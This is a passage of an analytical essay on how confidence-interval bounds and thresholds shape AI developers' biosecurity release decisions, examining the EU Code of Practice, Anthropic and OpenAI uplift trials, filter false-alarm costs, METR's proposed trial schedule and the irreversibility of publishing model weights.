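Some statisticians would object to the three verdicts. In a 2019 comment in *Nature*, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane called for an end to sorting results into significant and non-significant. They argued that values just outside an interval are nearly as compatible with the data as values just inside it, that values near the point estimate are the most compatible, and that 95% is an arbitrary convention. Reducing an interval to one end discards most of this information. Upper bounds of 2.79 and 2.81 are practically the same result, but only the first would rule out a threshold of 2.8.

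*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* makes a related argument about uplift trials. It says researchers should describe how AI changes what people do instead of testing whether uplift occurred, because the trials are not currently used in a "go/no-go" situation that needs one unambiguous answer. That premise was doubtful even when the paper appeared in December 2025, since developers had already tied releases to thresholds. Amazon has since used its trial for such a decision, adding safeguards against radiological misuse before a broader release.

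The usual reply is that a developer must either release the model or hold it back, so it needs a rule for deciding. If it hasn't said in advance what result would change its plans, it can describe almost any interval as reassuring. Without a rule, the three employees who disagreed about the invented trial would still disagree, and the most senior of them would probably make the decision.

Amrhein and his co-authors thought regulators and businesses should weigh the costs, benefits and probabilities of all the possible consequences, and not rely on statistical significance alone. This is close to the cost calculation for misses and false alarms, and it is better than a fixed bound when people can agree on the costs. Often they can't, or the developer won't publish its own estimates. A bound set in advance is then a crude substitute, but outsiders can at least check whether the developer followed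 it.

The objection is most convincing as advice about reporting. Researchers should publish the whole interval and describe it in words, because other people will have different thresholds. The developer should apply its rule separately and treat the verdict as a reason to act, not as a finding about the model.

### What the EU's code asks for

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists human uplift studies among the methods developers can use to assess risk. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

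The chapter requires evaluations to be internally and externally valid, and reproducible. Much of its more detailed guidance concerns errors that a confidence interval leaves out. Developers have to draw out at least as much of a model's capability as the relevant attackers could. Their evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for evaluating most of the risks it covers, which is much less time than the laboratory trial needed.

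Developers must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for poor elicitation, later improvements in capability and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Adding it is much like widening an interval. But the measure on safety margins requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". It does not set a confidence level or specify which end of an interval to use.

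Even so, an upper bound suits the code better than a lower one. A developer that signs the code may proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable, so the burden of proof is on the developer. It could meet this requirement by comparing the threshold with the upper end of the widened interval, which in the example is 4 instead of 2.62. The developer must also tell the EU's AI Office what foreseeable conditions would undermine its justification for proceeding. If the justification is based on the laboratory trial, one such condition would be a new model that reliably chooses the right pieces of DNA.

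## How the choice of bound changes a release decision

The EU's code leaves developers to choose which end of an interval to use. Anthropic's decisions about its Claude models show how one developer has made that choice, because it has published its trial results, thresholds and conclusions.

### Claude Opus 4 and the missing interval

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to choose between two sets of safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Levels. The stricter set, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a biological or similar weapon.

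Part of the evidence for the Opus 4 release decision was the two-day trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), people with only the internet scored 25% ± 13% on average, while people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53. It had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The estimate was below both figures, but Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the higher risk level and released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

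Anthropic gave no interval for the ratio and didn't explain the "±" in its description of the trial. It could be the standard deviation of individual scores, the standard error of the average, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average. The table gives the ratio's interval under each reading, calculated with the log method and assuming nine people per group (the actual groups had eight to ten). It also covers Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model in the same trial, whose users scored 42% ± 11%.

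| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4, 95% interval | Sonnet 4, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.7 to 3.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.5 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The first two readings are plausible. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic treats the "±" beside its refusal rates as a margin of error, which slightly favours the second. The third is hard to believe because, with nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39 points. Scores that average 25% can vary that much only if nearly everyone scores close to 0 or 100%.

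### Three rules applied to Opus 4

All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so the trial doesn't show whether the uplift is above or below 2.8, whatever the "±" means. A developer that judged by the lower bound or the point estimate of 2.53 would have kept the ordinary safeguards, because both are below 2.8. Only an upper-bound rule leads to the decision that Anthropic made. Like the makers of diabetes drugs under the FDA's 2008 rule, Anthropic had to show that a risk was small, but its trial had too few participants to do so.

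The decision also looks reasonable given how bad each possible error would be. With a flat prior, the probability that uplift exceeds 2.8 is about 29% on the first reading and 36% on the second. Adding the safeguards was therefore right if omitting needed safeguards is more than about 2.5 times as bad as adding unneeded ones on the first reading, or 1.8 times as bad on the second. Few people who worry about bioweapons would put the ratio lower.

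Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with the ordinary safeguards. On the first reading, the upper bound on its uplift is 2.5, which rules out an uplift of 2.8. On the second, the upper bound is 3.0, which doesn't rule out 2.8, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.7, which narrowly does. A one-sided 95% upper bound would therefore reproduce both of Anthropic's decisions on either plausible reading.

Anthropic didn't say whether it used an upper bound. It said only that the Opus 4 result was "sufficiently close" to the threshold. How close is close enough depends on the size of the trial. With about 110 people per arm and the same averages and standard deviation (13 points), the upper bound would have been just under 2.8, and an estimate of 2.53 would have been good evidence that uplift was acceptable.

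Deloitte's biosecurity experts also spent three days questioning the models and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the work. Anthropic ran two long virology tasks without human participants, on which a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 and a score above 80% would rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%, between the two thresholds on both tasks, and Anthropic cleared it anyway. So expert judgment already counted for a lot in 2025, even with numerical thresholds.

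No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, because the internet-only group averaged 25% and a perfect score would have been only four times that. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to meet, since the largest possible gain was 75 points.

### A near miss and a moved benchmark

By November 2025, Anthropic was applying ASL-3 to its strongest models. The harder question was whether a model had reached the next threshold, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic registered two warning signals in advance: an uplift of more than 2 in average scores, and an average of fewer than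 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, among people with the model. A single critical failure would probably make the whole protocol useless.

People with the model averaged 66.8%, and the uplift was 1.97, so the internet-only group must have averaged about 34%. If one of the ten people in the model arm had scored 10 points higher, the ratio would have reached 2. Anthropic's text gives no interval for the uplift. If scores varied by 13 points from person to person, as they may have in the Opus 4 trial, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5.

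Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would have liked. The estimate of 1.97, against a warning signal of 2, barely fits that conclusion, and the upper bound does not. Anthropic treated this result more leniently than 2.53 against 2.8, even though 1.97 was closer to the cutoff. Its defence is that 2 was a deliberately cautious warning signal, not the danger threshold itself, and that a good written protocol may not lead to success in a laboratory. The second signal was also absent, since people with the model averaged 5.8 critical failures. The defence is fair, but it makes the verdict depend on how Anthropic interprets its own signal.

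Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released the following April, reports the same kind of trial with a different benchmark.

| Model | People with the model | People with only the internet | Average critical failures with the model | Benchmark when Anthropic reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 5.8 | Fewer than 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 | Fewer than 1.8 |
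| Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | 4.3 | Fewer than 1.8 |

Fewer critical failures mean more danger, so a cautious reader looks at the lower end of the interval. The choice of bound hardly matters against the April benchmark of 1.8, because protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and even the best one had two. Against the November benchmark of 4.5, the point estimate of 4.3 would have been a warning signal, although an interval around it would probably have included 4.5.

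Moving the benchmark therefore changed the result more than any choice of bound could have. Anthropic had said in November that it might revise the figure, and in April it gave as its reason that the protocol for this virus is already published. It now counted the trial as evidence about known weapons instead of new ones. Readers need to know whether Anthropic chose 1.8 before or after seeing the results, but it doesn't say in its description.

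Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic said it would have treated a 4 from at least a third of them as a sign of the more advanced capability, but none of them gave a 4. If the experts were a random sample of their field, which they weren't, the 95% upper bound on the share who would give a 4 would be about 21%. There were enough experts to put this bound below Anthropic's threshold of a third, so the result is a rough rule-out of the more advanced capability.

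### Judgments near the border

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy and said it would put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out. It now assesses two kinds of chemical and biological weapons capability, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known types of weapon, while CB-2 concerns new weapons.

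In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 answered the two questions very differently. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some of them lifted and is for vetted partners. Anthropic wrote that strong results would lead it to classify the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This rule works like an upper bound, though without a number, because the burden is on showing that the model is safe.

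Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. The human trials behind the judgment were very small. In one, five teams of three people planned a catastrophic biological attack. In another, seven people with doctorates planned a chemical attack with the model and three did so with only the internet. A 95% interval for the difference in average marks between groups of seven and three would extend about 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which is wide enough to include almost any realistic effect.

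Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 was an exercise about protecting crops from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

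The definition had also changed. In April, CB-2 meant the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged then that many models already gave significant help in the literal sense, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, CB-2 meant the ability to substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of making a new bioweapon, which might well have met the April definition.

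Anthropic decided that Fable 5 did not cross the threshold, but still launched it with new filters on advanced biology because Anthropic thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. The extra safeguards were sensible for a result so close to the threshold, but they mean that outsiders can no longer predict the release decision from the threshold finding.

The pattern continued in September with Anthropic's *System Card* on Mythos 5.1, for which three chemistry experts rated the model's help. On the same scale from 0 to 4, two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, and its usual 95% interval runs from −2.3 to 6.3, beyond both ends of the scale. Biology experts gave a median of 2. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas and mistakes that only experts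 would catch, and again kept the extra filters.

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed with the verdict, but objected that it depended on so few experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological assessment. More experts would help only if Anthropic also said what pattern of ratings would change the verdict, as it had for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also said that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The value-of-information argument supports skipping them when a model is far from the threshold, but much less so when Anthropic itself says that the previous model was near the border. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same verdict (CB-1, not CB-2) and the same safeguards (the expanded filters).

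By November, the measure had changed too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that reproducing teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In June, graders had estimated 72.5 days for Mythos 5. The June and November figures estimate different things, because the June exercise was about a crop disease and the November scenarios were about viruses that infect bacteria and about rare-earth metals. The drop over those five months therefore does not reflect a much less useful model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

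Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, a more precise interval wouldn't help much, because there would be no threshold to compare it with.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI reports 95% intervals for test scores, but its recent judgments about dangerous capabilities also rely heavily on experts. Turner (2026) gives an example in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. An outside company tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. OpenAI said it did not yet have even an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

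In the second, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get dangerous new ideas from a version of the model without its usual restrictions. They concluded that it was weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats. Their opinion is useful, but a sample of two can rule out very little. If both fail to get something from a model, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would succeed is 78%.

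OpenAI has used the language of upper bounds for hacking. It announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, the highest level in its safety policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra went further, stating that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools, the model can find new flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and develop attacks on them largely by itself. OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

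It is easier to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold than one set as an uplift ratio. If testers watch a model break into a series of well-protected systems, they have shown that it can, and they don't need a control group. An uplift threshold depends on how much more people can do with the model than without it, which testers can't learn from a single success.

| Decision | Interval for the human evidence | What fits the decision | Part played by expert judgment |
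|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4: add safeguards | "±" on scores, unexplained | Upper bound | Supported the trial |
| Opus 4.5: below the next threshold | None in the text | Point estimate, just | Large |
| Mythos Preview: below CB-2 | None in the text | Any bound, with the April benchmark | Large |
| Mythos 5: below CB-2, but add filters | None in the text | No numerical threshold | Decisive |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: weak at new biological threats | None | No numerical threshold | Two experts' verdict |

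### What a false alarm costs

Fable 5's filters show that caution can burden some users much more than others. At launch in June 2026, the filters blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even with that low average, someone studying proteins would trigger the filters all day, while a programmer might never trigger them.

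Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their lab results or get help with a biology course. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic said it had expected the filters to frustrate legitimate users and had accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for better filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

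False alarms can happen in two ways. A filter can block a harmless question, even if the model really is dangerous. The developer can also filter a model whose true uplift is below the threshold, in which case the filters protect nobody and every block is unnecessary. Counting blocked questions doesn't show which situation the developer is in, and it gives a student's homework the same weight as a delayed drug project.

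Better filters reduce how much evidence of danger a developer needs before restricting a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that withholding a harmless model costs 10 and releasing a dangerous one costs 90. By the cost formula, the developer should withhold the model if the probability of danger is above 10%. If it can instead add filters that cost harmless users only 1.5 and stop misuse about as well as withholding the model would, the filters are worthwhile at any probability above 1.6%.

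So it is reasonable to act on weak evidence when safeguards impose little burden. This is the best answer to the complaint that an upper-bound rule restricts harmless models, and it explains why Anthropic could decide that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 and still add filters. The answer is less convincing for drug researchers, because the filters in August were nearly as restrictive for them as having no access. Anthropic's remedy is to vet them. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing biomedical research to apply for Mythos, while Fable 5.2 kept its biology safeguards.

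### Slow trials and fast releases

A developer usually can't get a narrower interval before it has to decide on a release. METR pointed out in February 2026 that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too short for a rigorous trial. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's laboratory trial. Developers used to rely on benchmarks instead, because a model that scored worse than experts was probably not much help to anyone. Most models now beat experts on those tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model would help a malicious user.

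METR proposes that researchers run large trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, instead of trying to fit one into every release. They would use the trials to check what benchmark scores mean. Between trials, developers would still use benchmarks to judge each model. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so once researchers have recruited participants, adding a second or third model is fairly simple. METR thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, rather than money, since the laboratory trial cost roughly as much as building a leading biology benchmark.

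Under this plan, developers would release models before anyone had measured the models' uplift. If trials start every six months and last two months, the trial of a model released at a random time would end about five months after release on average, and analysis would take further time. METR argues that a somewhat higher risk for a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards.

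Good filters take months to develop, so METR treats when to start building safeguards and when to rely on them as separate questions. A developer could use different parts of the interval for these two decisions. An upper bound above the threshold would be enough reason to start building filters, since a mistake would waste only some engineering time. Switching them on for every user might need stronger evidence, such as a point estimate above the threshold. Starting early may also lead to better filters, since Fable 5's first ones were crude partly because Anthropic wanted to launch quickly.

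### Releases that nobody can reverse

As METR says, its argument fails when nobody can roll the release back, when the stakes between trials are too high, or when the next trial is too far away. The clearest case is a model with published weights, since people can strip the safeguards from their own copies and the developer can't undo that, whatever a later trial finds.

Suppose a dangerous model does the same amount of harm each month that criminals can use it. If it runs on the developer's servers, a trial exposes the danger after six months and the developer fixes it. If the weights are public, the harm continues for five years, until the model is obsolete. A miss therefore does ten times as much harm when the weights are public. Say that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm for the hosted model and 50 times as bad for the published one.

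The developer should not release the model, even on its own servers, if the probability that uplift exceeds the developer's threshold is above 17%, and should not publish the weights if that probability is above 2%. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the probability that the models at least doubled success on a typical task was about 13%. A developer with that result and a threshold of a twofold increase should release the model on its own servers and keep the weights private.

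| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | 5 | 50 |
| Hold back if the probability is above | 17% | 2% |
| Matching one-sided upper bound | 83% | 98% |
| Value of that bound in the laboratory trial | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Decision with a threshold of 2 | Release | Hold back |

Both columns show upper bounds from the same data and differ only in confidence level. By these figures, a developer that applied a 95% bound to every release would be too strict with the hosted model and slightly too lax with the published one.

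The harm from each kind of error is open to dispute. Researchers can study and adapt published weights more freely than a hosted model, so a false alarm may also do more harm. And if someone else has already published an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little harm. But a developer that wrongly withholds weights can still publish them later, and it can't recall them once they are published.

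Even a hosted model's release isn't fully reversible. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. A developer that expects to fix mistakes after release should include the chance of theft when estimating the harm from a miss.

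A developer that wants to publish weights can reduce the problem by first offering the model on its own servers, then including it in the next large trial, and publishing the weights only if the upper bound is below the threshold. Because the trial would follow the first release, participants could also use the tools and techniques other people had built around the model by then.
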